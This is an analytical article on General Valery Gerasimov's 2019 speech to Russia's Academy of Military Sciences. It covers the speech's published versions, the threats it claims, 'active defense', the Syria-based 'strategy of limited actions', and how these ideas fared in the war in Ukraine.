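# Valery Gerasimov's 2019 speech "Vectors of the Development of Military Strategy"

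## The speech, its published versions and the threat it describes

"Vectors of the Development of Military Strategy" is a speech that General Valery Gerasimov, chief of Russia's General Staff, gave in Moscow on 2 March 2019. The General Staff plans and directs Russia's armed forces. Gerasimov spoke to the Academy of Military Sciences, a Russian learned society for the study of war. He described the threats he saw to Russia, chiefly from the United States, and told military researchers what to work on. He also named two strategies: "active defense" against major powers and "limited actions" by small forces abroad. Western analysts gave the speech unusual attention, partly because many of them had misread an earlier one.

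### The speaker and the conference

Gerasimov, born in Kazan in 1955, began his career in tank and motorized rifle units. Thomas (2019), in *General Staff Chief Valery Gerasimov*, recounts that Gerasimov served in Chechnya soon after graduating from the General Staff Academy in 1997. He later commanded the Leningrad, Moscow and Central military districts, and became chief of the General Staff and first deputy defense minister in November 2012. President Vladimir Putin tasked him with rearming the forces and improving their structure and command. Michael Kofman, in *Russia's armed forces under Gerasimov, the man without a doctrine*, calls Gerasimov a representative of Russian military officialdom. It makes sense to read the speech, too, as the view of an institution.

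The Academy meets every February or March, and the chief of the General Staff traditionally gives the main address. According to MEMRI, a Washington institute that translates foreign media, the 2019 attendees were Academy members, senior Defense Ministry officials, people from the presidential administration and both houses of parliament, and civilian scientists. Their discussions largely determine the direction of Russian military science, which in Russia means the field of forecasting future wars and working out how to fight them. Johnson (2019) writes in *General Gerasimov on the Vectors of the Development of Military Strategy* that the chiefs also use the occasion to present their view of threats and reforms to the public at home and, increasingly, to foreigners.

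Putin ordered a new military doctrine in December 2018, and Roger McDermott, in Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Gerasimov Unveils Russia's 'Strategy of Limited Actions'*, thought it highly likely that the speech would help shape it.

### Which text is the speech?

The words came out in stages. A day after the conference, the writer of *Russia's "Strategy of Limited Actions"* (2019), a post on a blog about Russian defense policy, had only fragments from news agencies to work with. Three Russian publications then carried the address:

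- *Krasnaya Zvezda* (Red Star), the Defense Ministry's newspaper, on 4 March, as "Vectors of the Development of Military Strategy";
- *Voyenno-Promyshlennyy Kuryer* (Military-Industrial Courier), a defense weekly, in its issue no. 9, under a headline about General Staff plans for strikes on decision-making centers, launchers and the "fifth column";
- the Academy's own journal, in its issue no. 2, as "The Development of Military Strategy in Contemporary Conditions. Tasks of Military Science".

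Analysts disagree about whether *Krasnaya Zvezda* printed the full text of the speech. McDermott wrote that it did. Fridman (2019), in *On the "Gerasimov Doctrine"*, called the newspaper's version a short summary and said that the full address appeared a few days later in the *Kuryer*.

The evidence favors McDermott. MEMRI labels its English translation of the *Krasnaya Zvezda* text "excerpts", but the translation's thirteen headed sections match the topics McDermott lists, in the same order. Fridman quotes six passages from the *Kuryer* version, and all six are in MEMRI's translation, including the target of 475,000 contract soldiers by the end of 2025. An outline is unlikely to have contained them all. The Academy's journal seems to have published much the same speech, since the main points that Monaghan takes from it in *How Moscow Understands War and Military Strategy* (2020) also appear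 in the newspaper.

The later versions could still contain extra sentences. A "full text" is also not necessarily a transcript, and Stefanovich (2019), in *What to Make of General Gerasimov's Latest 'Doctrine'*, describes the published speech as adapted for the general public. Fridman's description would have fit the previous year better. Nielsen (2018) noted in *Gerasimov on the characteristics of modern warfare* that in March 2018 *Krasnaya Zvezda* published an account of a Gerasimov speech with many quotations but no complete transcript.

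MEMRI's English translation is worth checking against the long passages that Thomas, Johnson, McDermott and Fridman translate in their own articles. MEMRI has Gerasimov calling strategy the "art of locomotion of troops", but Thomas's version, the art of command and control, makes more sense. MEMRI also describes Russia as "proactively" neutralizing threats, while Thomas and Johnson both write "preemptive", which sounds much more threatening.

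### What Gerasimov meant by military strategy

Gerasimov defined strategy as "a system of knowledge and action to prevent, prepare and conduct war". This is narrower than the usual Western sense, in which almost any long-term plan can count as a strategy. Monaghan explains that in Russian usage, military strategy is the highest sphere of military art, the art of higher command that links the theory of war to its practice. It is explicitly subordinate to state policy, so politicians set the state's goals and military strategists work out how to prevent, prepare for or fight the war that may follow.

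States also use political, economic, diplomatic and informational pressure against each other. Gerasimov said that these non-military measures now play a large part in conflicts and affect how wars end. But he treated them as separate fields with their own strategies and resources, and said of the military's role that "we must coordinate these, rather than direct them". He still saw the main business of strategy as preparing for war and waging it, primarily with the armed forces.

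This rule is easy to misstate in paraphrase. McDermott (2019), in *Gerasimov Appeals for Military Science to Forge New Forms of Combat*, has Gerasimov describing modern warfare as the armed forces "directing both military and non-military means", which is close to the opposite of what he said. Monaghan reports the rule correctly from the Academy's journal. Johnson uses the rule to draw a useful distinction. Below the threshold of open war, non-military pressure is the main instrument, backed by the threat of force. Once fighting starts, force becomes the main instrument, and non-military measures only create better conditions for using it.

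Thomas compared the 2019 speech with the six that Gerasimov had given to the Academy since 2013. The 2013 speech was about the "forms and methods" of warfare, and Gerasimov called eleven times for new ones. His next two speeches were about the General Staff's role in organizing the country's defense, and the second drew on the lessons of the Second World War. In 2016 and 2017 he discussed "hybrid" war, a mixture of military and non-military attack that he attributed to the United States, and in 2018 he discussed future wars. He barely mentioned strategy in 2017, but in 2019 he used the term "military strategy" 23 times and mentioned the tasks of military science nearly 16 times.

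Gerasimov's treatment of strategy changed along with the word count. In two earlier talks he had said that each conflict has its own logic, an idea he took from the Soviet theorist Alexander Svechin, and Thomas understood him to mean that strategy could not be fixed in advance. In 2019 he listed several strategies, from annihilation and attrition to nuclear deterrence and "indirect actions", then added Russia's own. He asked researchers for universal principles as well as principles for particular cases. Drones, robots and new weapons were old themes, and Thomas inferred from their return that the scientists had not been heeding Gerasimov, though that is a guess. The word count also needs some caution, because military strategy was the conference's key theme that year. Still, the speech named and organized matters that Gerasimov had earlier handled piecemeal.

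### The threat picture

Gerasimov began with the claim that Russia's "geopolitical rivals" were no longer content with local conflicts and were preparing for war against a "high-tech adversary". Johnson notes that he meant Russia. Such a war would combine information warfare with precision-guided missiles and bombs launched from the air, the sea and space.

He then turned to arms control. The United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. It had just suspended its participation in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, and it might refuse to extend New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. It was also setting up a space force and moving troops and bases up to Russia's borders.

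Gerasimov made headlines by accusing the United States and its allies of destroying unwanted governments through "color revolutions", the Russian term for mass uprisings that officials in Moscow regard as organized by the West. He gave Iraq, Libya and Ukraine as past cases and Venezuela as a current one. He said the Pentagon had begun work on a new strategy called "Trojan Horse", which would use the "protest potential of the fifth column" (a country's own discontented citizens) to destabilize the state while precision weapons hit its most important targets.

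No American strategy called "Trojan Horse" is known. Leonid Bershidsky traced the origin of the name in a 2019 Moscow Times column, *Russian Generals' Biggest Fear?* On 19 February, General David Goldfein, chief of staff of the US Air Force, spoke at the Brookings Institution in Washington. The German online magazine *Telepolis* wrote that Goldfein's ideas were "reminiscent of the Trojan Horse", and the Russian state agency RIA Novosti connected Gerasimov's remark with the talk. Neither Goldfein nor *Telepolis* had mentioned a fifth column.

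Goldfein did talk about multi-domain operations. In Brookings' transcript, *A Conversation with the Chief of Staff of the Air Force* (2019), he describes fusing information from every service and ally into one picture, then using land, sea, air, space and cyberspace forces together to overwhelm an opponent. He argued that an adversary who believed America could do this would be deterred. He also imagined Russia or China spotting an F-35 stealth fighter in its airspace and learning that the aircraft had not come alone. Bershidsky supposed that the hidden aircraft were *Telepolis*'s wooden horse. Stefanovich likewise blames Russian media for attaching the fifth column to Goldfein's plan. Gerasimov cited no source, so this chain is only a likely reconstruction.

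Thomas and Johnson both object to Gerasimov's account of the threat, on different grounds. Thomas, writing for the US military's European Command, thinks it is false. Gerasimov complained about NATO forces near Russia's borders without mentioning that Russia had taken Crimea and sent troops into eastern Ukraine, and about dying treaties without mentioning Russian violations. Thomas also finds the argument inconsistent, because Gerasimov often boasts that Russian weapons have no equal in the West, which should make the West the frightened side. He also asks why Washington, if it wanted to put Russia in its place, didn't do so in the 1990s, when Russia was weakest. His point about the omissions is the strongest. The point about the 1990s is weaker, because American restraint then is poor evidence about American plans in 2019.

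Johnson focuses more on how old the fear is than on whether it is justified. Moscow has regarded color revolutions as a Western weapon since the early 2000s, and has worried about conventional precision strikes since the Gulf War of 1990–1991. Russian leaders and analysts began to treat the two as a combined threat after NATO's air campaign in Libya in 2011. "Trojan Horse" was a new name for that combination. The one real change Johnson finds is that Gerasimov blamed the United States more openly. Russia's 2014 military doctrine called NATO's activity an external "danger", a milder category than "threat", and Gerasimov went somewhat further.

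Pavel Felgenhauer, in Eurasia Daily Monitor's *A New Version of the 'Gerasimov Doctrine'?* (2019), worried that the label might give the Kremlin an excuse to use the army against protesters, by treating protest at home as one half of an American attack. Goble's *Russian Military Finds a Way to Have a Domestic Control Role* (2019) reports a similar view from the Russian analyst Aleksandr Golts. Golts added that the high command wanted a share of crowd control because it had watched the security service and the interior ministry gain influence in the Kremlin by doing this work.

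In MEMRI's translation, though, Gerasimov gives the army no task against demonstrators. He speaks of sabotage and terrorism, and of several ministries jointly protecting critical infrastructure when an enemy tries to spread chaos. The strikes he announces are aimed at decision-making centers and missile launchers; only the *Kuryer*'s headline adds the "fifth column" to the targets. Felgenhauer's reading is therefore a fair warning about how officials could use the speech, because Gerasimov already classes protest as a weapon, which is a first step toward using the army against demonstrators.

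### The "Gerasimov Doctrine"

Much of the excitement in March 2019 stemmed from Gerasimov's first address to the Academy as chief, in early 2013. The *Kuryer* printed it that February as "The Value of Science Is in the Foresight", and HuffPost later carried Robert Coalson's English translation of its key parts. Gerasimov wrote that the line between war and peace was blurring. One of his charts showed a four-to-one ratio of non-military to military methods. His main example was the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in 2010, and he implied that Washington had devised the methods he described.

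A year later Russia seized Crimea with covert forces and backed an armed rebellion in eastern Ukraine. Western readers went back to the article and took it for the plan behind these operations. Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russia, called the supposed plan the "Gerasimov Doctrine", a name that became much more widely known than the article.

Galeotti later apologized in print for coining the term "Gerasimov doctrine". As Fridman quotes him, the doctrine "doesn't exist", and pretending that it did kept the West from understanding the different challenge that Russia posed. Fridman adds that the ideas were not Gerasimov's own, since he drew on two other officers, Sergey Chekinov and Sergey Bogdanov. In Fridman's view, Gerasimov was really addressing Russia's political leaders, who had come to believe that they could win conflicts without the army, and he was arguing for investment in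 it. The rule about coordinating non-military measures fits that reading well. Felgenhauer also heard in the rule some irritation at the Western legend of the doctrine.

The legend still persisted. *The New York Times* reported the 2019 speech under a headline about "information" operations as a form of war, although Fridman points out that Gerasimov gave that subject only one short section.

These addresses are better read as what Johnson calls "vector checks", which show where Russian military thinking is already heading and seldom announce anything new. He found no startling revelations in this one, and nearly every theme in it had already appeared in the 2014 doctrine. He argues that such speeches become useful when the reader compares them with other official statements and with Russia's weapons purchases, exercises and operations.

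## Active defense: acting before the enemy does

Gerasimov presented active defense as Russia's answer to the "Trojan Horse" strategy he attributed to the Pentagon. He defined it in one sentence, saying that it fits the defensive character of Russia's military doctrine and provides for measures to neutralize threats to the state ahead of time. He didn't say how far ahead or by what means, and analysts have argued about both ever since.

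Translators disagree about the key word, rendering it as "proactive", "preemptive" or, in Pavel Felgenhauer's article in Eurasia Daily Monitor, "preventive measures". Western strategists usually distinguish these terms. A preemptive strike hits an enemy who is about to attack, a preventive strike targets a danger that may be years away, and a proactive measure needn't be a strike at all. Gerasimov mixed them, and even in MEMRI's milder translation he goes on to say that Russia must "preempt the enemy with our preventive measures".

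Specialists also vary their wording. *Russian Military Strategy* (Kofman, Fink and colleagues, 2021) uses "preemptive" when quoting Gerasimov's definition, but "proactively" when quoting General Vladimir Zarudnitskiy, head of the General Staff's academy, who repeats the definition almost word for word. The choice of word therefore can't establish how aggressive the strategy is, and the measures themselves are better evidence.

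### From foresight to surprise

Gerasimov arranges his principles by stage of conflict. To prevent war, the state must forecast political and military developments to spot dangers in time to respond. To prepare for war, it must keep the armed forces constantly ready to fight and mobilize, and build up strategic reserves. Once war begins, it must coordinate military and non-military measures, with the armed forces in the decisive role, and act decisively, continuously and by surprise. Russia should also find an opponent's weak points quickly and threaten "unacceptable damage" to seize and keep the initiative.

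Gerasimov gave these as principles of strategy in general, later in the speech, after he had named active defense. Johnson and Kofman's team both treat them as the content of the concept, which seems fair, since it would otherwise have very little. Surprise is hard to reconcile with defense. A defender can surprise an attacker with a counterattack, but a country that wants surprise and the initiative at the very start of a war has to move first.

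### A threat for a threat

In the speech's most quoted line, on deterrence, Gerasimov said Western policy forced Russia to "respond to the threat by creating a threat". This meant planning strikes on decision-making centers and on the launchers of cruise missiles aimed at Russian territory. Johnson points out that Putin had already announced this. Stefanovich called the stance unpleasant but understandable, given the collapse of arms control agreements. It also gives Russia a reason to act early, because hitting a launcher is much more useful before it has fired.

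Just before he spoke of creating a threat, Gerasimov had listed the new weapons that would make it credible, most of which Putin had shown off in his addresses to parliament in 2018 and 2019:

- Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle, and Sarmat, an intercontinental ballistic missile;
- Kinzhal ("Dagger"), a ballistic missile launched from aircraft, and Peresvet, a laser weapon;
- Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, both of which he said Russia had tested successfully;
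- Zircon, a hypersonic missile for the navy, which was still in the planning stage.

He added that Russia had decided to develop hypersonic ground-based missiles of medium and shorter range, the class that the INF Treaty banned. He promised that all this would fit within the planned budget and wouldn't draw Russia into an arms race. He said that 82 percent of the weapons in the nuclear forces were modern.

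Poseidon and Burevestnik are an odd fit for this strategy because they are meant for nuclear retaliation. They would be of little use for neutralizing a threat in a crisis that both sides still hoped to contain. Long-range conventional missiles suit that purpose better, and Gerasimov asked military scientists to improve both nuclear and non-nuclear deterrence.

Territorial defense covers the home front, and Monaghan counts it as a third feature of Russian strategy, alongside active defense and limited actions. Gerasimov wanted ministries to agree in advance who would have which powers when a military threat grew. He called their joint protection of critical infrastructure a new question in the theory of strategy. Johnson notes that territorial defense had already featured prominently in the military doctrines of 2010 and 2014.

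### The CNA reconstruction

The speech leaves out how Russia would fight. Kofman and his colleagues at CNA, a research center outside Washington, tried to fill this gap using Russian military journals, dictionaries and encyclopedias. They found that in the 1920s "active defense" was already a tactical term for defenders counterattacking instead of sitting in their trenches. Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, one of the leading Soviet commanders of the time, disliked the idea because he thought it required as many troops as the attacker had, and that an army with that many troops should be attacking.

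The term came back in the late 1980s. Soviet politicians had adopted a defensive doctrine in 1987, but the generals went on planning offensives, partly from habit and partly because they couldn't see how defense alone would end a war. Active defense was a compromise in which Soviet forces would absorb the first blow, then counterattack until the enemy had lost his gains. Soviet writers mostly left out striking first because they were thinking chiefly of nuclear weapons and saw no benefit in using them preemptively.

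Before Gerasimov's speech, *The Unsettling View From Moscow* (2017), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, described a rising number of senior Russian strategists who wanted a doctrine of preemption. They argued that Russia should be ready to use conventional or limited nuclear force first if an attack on its vital interests looked imminent.

Russian planners expect an attack to come as a massed strike by aircraft and missiles. Kofman and colleagues trace this fear to the German air attacks of 1941 and to Cold War worries about NATO airpower. The strike would come in the initial period of war, which lasts a matter of weeks, and would target command posts, forces and key infrastructure across the country. Russia expects to be the weaker side, and its first task is to avoid losing in those weeks.

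On the ground, active defense takes the form of maneuver defense. Troops give up land to save the army, avoiding a decisive battle and falling back by stages while artillery, mines and short counterattacks wear the enemy down. One Russian theorist hoped this could raise the usual loss ratio from three attackers per defender to six. Kofman's team found that Russian officers no longer expected continuous front lines like those of the world wars, because nobody in Europe had enough troops to man them.

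Meanwhile, Russia would attack the enemy's rear in what its planners call the "strategic operation for the destruction of critically important targets". These include command and communications centers, power stations, bridges, ports and arms factories. The aim is to damage the enemy's economy and will to fight until he accepts a settlement, and seizing territory matters much less.

Kofman had explained the reasoning in his earlier essay. Russian strategy has almost no place for deterrence by denial, which means convincing an enemy that his attack would fail, because a defense that good would cost too much. Threatening to inflict pain is cheaper, but this approach is vulnerable to an enemy who is willing to endure it. Kofman and colleagues doubt that the Russian military believed it could win a long war of attrition, and they think it was counting on the United States being unwilling to fight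 one.

### One crisis, step by step

Kofman and colleagues mention Belarus as a place where a local war could become regional if a coalition joined. Their account of Russian planning would apply to an imaginary crisis there roughly as follows.

1. Protests threaten the government in Minsk, and Moscow blames the West. Russia applies diplomatic, economic and informational pressure, and its army holds exercises nearby.
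2. NATO sends troops and aircraft to Poland and the Baltic states. Russian planners now see a "period of military threat". Units deploy and test weapons, to show that an attack would be costly.
3. Bombers and ships with cruise missiles move into range. To the General Staff this looks like preparation for the massed strike, and it asks the political leadership for permission to act. A few conventional missiles hit an airfield or a command post, doing enough damage to frighten NATO but not enough to make it feel that it has to fight.
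4. NATO fights anyway. Russia tries to blunt the air attack, bombs the bases it comes from, trades land for time, and strikes power stations, ports and headquarters across Europe.
5. If conventional weapons fail, Russia may use a nuclear weapon as a demonstration, or one or several shorter-range ones against military targets. It reserves its strategic nuclear forces mainly for retaliation.

At the third step, defense becomes attack, even though nobody has fired at Russia yet. NATO may have sent the same bombers only to discourage a Russian move into Belarus, so Russia's response depends on how the General Staff interprets the deployment. Kofman's team stresses that active defense does not necessarily mean a preemptive strike, and Russia could stop at exercises and warnings. But the team also thinks Russia might begin attacking critical targets before Western leaders had concluded that war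 was coming.

### How defensive is it?

A study from RAND, another American research institute, gives less weight to the word "defense". Reach, Blanc and Geist (2022) did the research for *Russian Military Strategy* in 2021, before the invasion of Ukraine. They expected a weaker Russia to plan for a patient war of attrition, especially since its senior officers liked to cite Alexander Svechin, who had recommended strategic defense in the 1920s, but they found little evidence of such planning. Russian plans for the first weeks of a war emphasized preemption and destruction, on the assumption that NATO was already massing to attack. If war seemed inevitable, Russia would strike first with everything available. Reach, Blanc and Geist judged this closer to total war than to limited war.

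A Russian article from 2009 includes a diagram titled, in translation, "Sequence of retaliatory actions". The first step is discovering that the enemy is preparing a massed strike, and the second is attacking the ships and submarines that would launch its cruise missiles. Strikes on satellites, air defenses and headquarters follow, and infrastructure comes last. The "retaliation" therefore begins while the enemy is still preparing. A ten-year-old article is limited evidence of what Gerasimov meant in 2019, but its logic is very close to his.

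RAND and CNA agree about most of the targets and the importance of the opening weeks, but disagree about how hard Russia would hit at the start and what its army would do. CNA describes limited strikes that could stop a war, followed if necessary by a fighting retreat. RAND describes an all-out opening attack, with ground forces possibly advancing to force NATO into close combat. In the Russian writings that CNA reviewed, planners want to avoid heavy civilian casualties because they might stiffen the enemy's resolve, whereas RAND describes an effort to spread panic by destroying the infrastructure that supports daily life.

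The two accounts may partly describe different moments. Limited strikes make sense while Russian leaders still think they can prevent a war, and a massive one makes sense once they no longer do. RAND is more convincing on whether Russia planned to absorb the first blow, and much of CNA's own evidence supports RAND's view. Kofman and colleagues concede that "defensive" mostly describes who Russia expects to be at fault for the war, so a "defensive" strategy could still involve Russia striking first.

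Monaghan had reached a similar view in 2020. He argued that Western analysts had spent too long on the blurred line between war and peace and should look at the blurred line between offense and defense. He added that studying Moscow's view of itself as the defender didn't mean accepting it.

Johnson is more suspicious. He thinks "active defense" is partly a propaganda label that lets Russia present a long campaign against the existing international order as a reaction to Western aggression. He also says it relabels existing practice, and the history supports him on that. The label clearly has propaganda value, but officers also used it in professional journals when writing mainly for each other. Zarudnitskiy's article is one example, although the general repeats his chief's sentence almost verbatim and may only be showing loyalty. Johnson himself took the concept seriously, seeing in it a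 growing readiness to use force early.

### The invasion of Ukraine

In February 2022 Russia sent columns of troops toward Kyiv and across the north, east and south of Ukraine. Monaghan (2022), in *Victory, Defeat, and Russian Ways in War*, describes a failed attempt to win with a lightning strike. The invasion was a ground offensive for territory, and it used up much of the army. It is hard to recognize this as active defense, which plays down ground offensives, treats territory as secondary and tries to preserve the army's strength.

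The simplest explanation is that active defense was meant for surviving an attack by a richer and technologically stronger alliance, and Ukraine was neither richer nor technologically stronger than Russia. Kofman and colleagues had also warned, six months before the invasion, that a defensive strategy wouldn't stop the army from attacking if politicians told it to. They wrote that leaders often start wars believing their enemies have left them no choice. Since Russian military strategy is subordinate to state policy, the Kremlin could set the concept aside without repealing it.

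That lets the strategy off too lightly, though, because the assumptions underneath it were about modern war in general. Several of them did badly in Ukraine:

- The first weeks were supposed to be decisive, and the war has lasted for years.
- Long-range strikes on critical targets were supposed to break an opponent's will. According to Petersen, Schwartz and Rosa-Hernandez (2025), writing for CNA, Russia's strike campaign failed to break Ukraine's.
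- Continuous fronts were supposed to be obsolete. SCEEUS's *Strategic positional deadlock* (2026), from a Stockholm research center, describes a front on which neither side has been able to break through since 2023.
- A standing force at high readiness was supposed to be able to fight at once. A policy brief by CSDS (2025), a research center in Brussels, says that Russia relied on untested and undermanned tactical groups, which couldn't fight an intense war on that scale at short notice.

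The failure of the strikes is the weakest of these as evidence about a war with NATO, because Ukrainians are fighting for their country's existence. Russian planners were betting that Americans and Western Europeans would care much less about, say, Belarus, and the war in Ukraine doesn't test that. The front line is more damaging evidence, since Kofman's team reported a confident Russian belief that nobody could hold one any more, and Russia has since spent years trying to get through one.

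### Stockpiles and soldiers

Gerasimov made two practical claims that the war has tested. The first was that modern weapons are so complex that factories probably can't increase production quickly once fighting starts, so in peacetime the troops must already have everything they need. He wanted strategists to specify what kind of war the economy should prepare for, how it should keep working under attack and where its factories should go.

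Russia bought many weapons, but not enough for the war it ended up fighting. Kofman counted close to 500 tactical aircraft, more than 600 helicopters and 13 brigades of Iskander ballistic missiles bought since 2011, and put procurement, modernization and research at about half of the defense budget. Before the invasion, Reach and colleagues doubted that Russia had the munitions for a long strike campaign. By October 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Russian Military* described a force without sufficient stores of armor and advanced munitions. Gerasimov was right that stockpiles matter, but he gave the wrong impression of how long they would last. Filling warehouses in advance suits a war of a few weeks, but factories matter more in a war that lasts years.

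The second claim was that Russia would have 475,000 contract soldiers by the end of 2025 and would need fewer conscripts. By that deadline, in the fourth year of the war, a headcount no longer measured what he had promised, which was a peacetime army of trained professionals. The Institute for the Study of War describes an army that has reorganized itself to fight with "low-quality personnel". He also boasted that 96 percent of the commanders of combined-arms units and formations had combat experience in 2019, but much of that experience came from smaller wars and didn't prepare their units to fight together in a big one.

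### Doctrine after 2022

In 2025, Petersen and colleagues returned to the subject at CNA, where Kofman's team had written its study. They too read Russian military journals, and were surprised by how little had changed. Most Russian military thinkers believed that the war had confirmed their ideas. They blamed the setbacks on poor planning and Western support for Ukraine, and looked to artificial intelligence and better drones for solutions. Petersen and colleagues call this a mixture of confirmation bias and "technological fetishism". The plan for a war with NATO was still to prepare during the crisis, strike hard in the first weeks and undermine the enemy's will. Petersen and colleagues concluded that the Russian military had not embraced attrition.

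Jonsson (2026), in *A new face of war*, published by the NATO Defense College, seems to say the opposite. He finds that Russian strategists once again strongly value positional warfare and attrition, and calls this a pivot away from active defense, which had favored maneuver. He attributes this to the "transparent battlefield," where drones and satellites detect troops as they gather, so an army can no longer mass in secret for a breakthrough. The Swedish Defence Research Agency found the same cause in a parallel study, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI and NATO publish analyses on Russian warfare*.

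The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Jonsson also reports what Petersen and colleagues found, that the strategists' priority is to break the deadlock and make maneuver possible again. Russian officers can accept that attrition describes the current war and still hope to avoid it in the next one. Attrition was already part of active defense, which aimed to inflict such heavy losses on a stronger enemy that he gave up. The change is that officers who once hoped to wear down NATO while falling back now have to explain why their own attacks stall.

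Official doctrine has changed even less. In 2019 McDermott expected the speech to help shape a new military doctrine, and Johnson expected the next version to be more explicit about the United States and NATO as threats and to cover operations abroad in more detail. But the 2014 doctrine was still the latest in August 2021, and in May 2026 Monaghan found in *Moscow's views of the war of tomorrow* that formal doctrine was unchanged, with only tactical adaptations to the war. Moscow still pictures an American-led "21st century blitzkrieg" that opens with waves of missiles.

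Russia has kept the theory of a short, fast war but is now building an army for a long one. Kofman and colleagues understood active defense as a choice of a smaller, permanently ready force over the Soviet system of mass mobilization. Monaghan now sees Russia rebuilding large ground formations and preparing for full mobilization. A contributor to SCEEUS's *Russia's Way of War* (2025) argues that the Kremlin has returned to a modified Soviet model for running its armed forces.

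## Limited actions: the Syrian campaign as a model

Gerasimov based his other strategy, the "strategy of limited actions", on Russia's campaign in Syria, where Russian aircraft had been bombing the opponents of President Bashar al-Assad since September 2015. He told the Academy that this experience had opened a new practical area for strategy, protecting and promoting Russian interests outside Russia.

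It relies on a self-sufficient, highly mobile force built around whichever branch of the armed forces can contribute most. In Syria that was the Aerospace Forces, which include Russia's air force. In MEMRI's translation, Gerasimov names three conditions for success:

- winning and keeping information superiority;
- having command and support systems ready in advance;
- deploying the force covertly.

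Military strategists also had to coordinate Russian troops' military and non-military actions with those of friendly armies and local armed groups. Gerasimov did not specify how large such a force should be or how long it should stay. "Limited" refers to how much Russia commits, not to its aims or the damage it does.

### Getting there

Gerasimov had explained the deployment in a December 2017 interview with the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, which the US Army journal OE Watch translated in *General Gerasimov on the Syrian Campaign*. The General Staff had almost no experience of moving a force to a country that didn't border Russia. Its one precedent was Operation Anadyr, the Soviet deployment to Cuba in 1962. Snap inspections had at least given units practice in traveling long distances by air, rail and sea. Over about a month, Russia gathered 50 aircraft at Hmeimim, an airfield near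 the port of Latakia. The supply system and other infrastructure took longer because Russia had to build them.

Gerasimov said the deployment happened "with the utmost secrecy", but Fridman points out that the transfer of troops and equipment began in August 2015 and that news outlets and social networks reported it at the time, weeks before the first strikes on 30 September. Western governments were surprised anyway, and Fridman argues this was because they had never taken seriously Moscow's repeated statements that it wanted a larger role in the world. If he is right, secrecy mattered less in Syria than Gerasimov thought, and Russia can't count on Western governments to dismiss such statements next time.

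Gerasimov's list omits the host government's support, which seems more important than the conditions he includes. Assad wanted the Russians in Syria, and his government held an airfield and a port they could use. The Russian force became self-sufficient only after weeks of deliveries to a friendly country.

### Running the campaign

Russia directed operations from a command post at Hmeimim. Gerasimov said he reported to the defense minister every morning and evening, and that the minister reported to Putin in person once or twice a week. Putin set the objectives and followed the fighting in each sector. The OE Watch commentary infers that this arrangement saved time, since the General Staff didn't have to persuade each ministry in turn.

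Russian officers came to see command as the main lesson of the war. *The Russian Military's Lessons Learned in Syria* (Clark 2021), written for the Institute for the Study of War, describes their goal as "superiority of management", which means making correct decisions faster than the opponent and so forcing him to react. Commanders decide, scouts and sensors collect information, and units carry out orders, all at the same time. Clark compares this with American ideas of the 1990s about networked forces, and thinks Russia was catching up with the West more than innovating.

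Drones supplied much of the information. Gerasimov said in an interview that 60 to 70 were in the air on an average day, scouting, jamming and finding targets for aircraft and artillery. Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper, reported the figure from that interview as "up to 60".

His figures for air strikes are harder to accept. In the December 2017 interview he put the Russian average at 60 to 70 a day, with peaks of 120 to 140, and contrasted this with eight to ten a day by the American-led coalition. But in January of that year, according to TASS's *General Staff reports on Russia's air group success in Syria*, he had announced 19,160 sorties and more than 71,000 strikes since the campaign began. That is about 41 sorties and 150 strikes a day, so the January average is higher than the December peak. He may have counted each target or bomb in January and something broader in December. Either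 way, the comparison with the coalition is of little use unless we know what each side counted as a strike, and the number of strikes doesn't show what they achieved.

The Russians also flew in unusually favorable conditions. Clark reports that the Kremlin credited its air supremacy partly to its success in influencing U.S. and NATO actions. Washington agreed to arrangements for keeping the two air forces apart, but The Dupuy Institute's *Russian General Staff Chief Dishes On Military Operations In Syria* (2018) reports that the United States turned down Russian offers of joint planning and strikes.

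### Other people's infantry

The General Staff could send so few troops because Syrians did most of the ground fighting. Gerasimov said that Assad's army had taken losses but some of its units could still fight. They lacked the means to find targets, hit them and disrupt the enemy's command, which aircraft could provide. He described the enemy as practically a regular army, with about 59,000 fighters in September 2015, up to 1,500 tanks and armored vehicles, and about 1,200 guns and mortars.

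Gerasimov said the hardest task was organizing cooperation with the Syrian army and the various militias on its side. Russia attached a team of advisers to Syrian units at every level from battalion to division. Each team had an operations staff, an intelligence officer, an artilleryman, an engineer and interpreters. Gerasimov said that these officers "essentially plan the combat operations". Russia took whole staffs from its own divisions, brigades and battalions and paired them with Syrian ones, whereas the United States had recently formed a special brigade of about 800 experienced soldiers to train and advise foreign armies.

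Besides the air force, the Russian presence included special forces, military police, private military companies and a few ships, according to Clark. More than 48,000 Russian personnel had served in Syria by the end of 2017, most of them, according to The Dupuy Institute, for three months. Clark concludes that the Kremlin arranged these rotations to give as many officers as possible some combat experience, rather than give fewer officers more of it.

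For several years the campaign appeared successful. In *Syria and the Russian Armed Forces*, Kofman (2020) called it a "qualified success" from the Kremlin's point of view because it had achieved many of its original objectives, although the war wasn't over.

### The "humanitarian operation"

Gerasimov said that in Aleppo and Eastern Ghouta, a besieged district outside Damascus, the armed forces had carried out a "humanitarian operation" for the first time, moving civilians out of the conflict zone while the fighting went on. He presented this as a new way to use troops, in a passage that also covered post-conflict settlement.

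The United Nations Commission of Inquiry on Syria, by contrast, reported in March 2017 that the evacuation of eastern Aleppo amounted to the war crime of forced displacement. It found that the warring parties had agreed to the evacuation for strategic reasons, and that neither the safety of civilians nor military necessity justified it. In June 2018 the commission found that pro-government forces had committed a crime against humanity in Eastern Ghouta by bombing residential areas and denying food and medicine to the people trapped there.

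People in both places did need to escape, and some were surely safer for having left. But Gerasimov did not mention that they were in danger largely because Russia's ally had besieged and bombed them, with help from Russian aircraft in Aleppo. The role he gave Russian advisers also makes it difficult to treat the sieges as purely Syrian. The evacuations had an obvious military use, because emptying a district made it easier to capture and hold.

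### How much did Russia want?

Analysts in 2019 disagreed about whether Gerasimov's speech was looking back at Syria or ahead to other wars. McDermott, in Eurasia Daily Monitor, thought it was mostly looking back. In his view, Gerasimov had put the Syrian experience into general terms that might guide later decisions, but Russia lacked the economic and military means to project power around the world.

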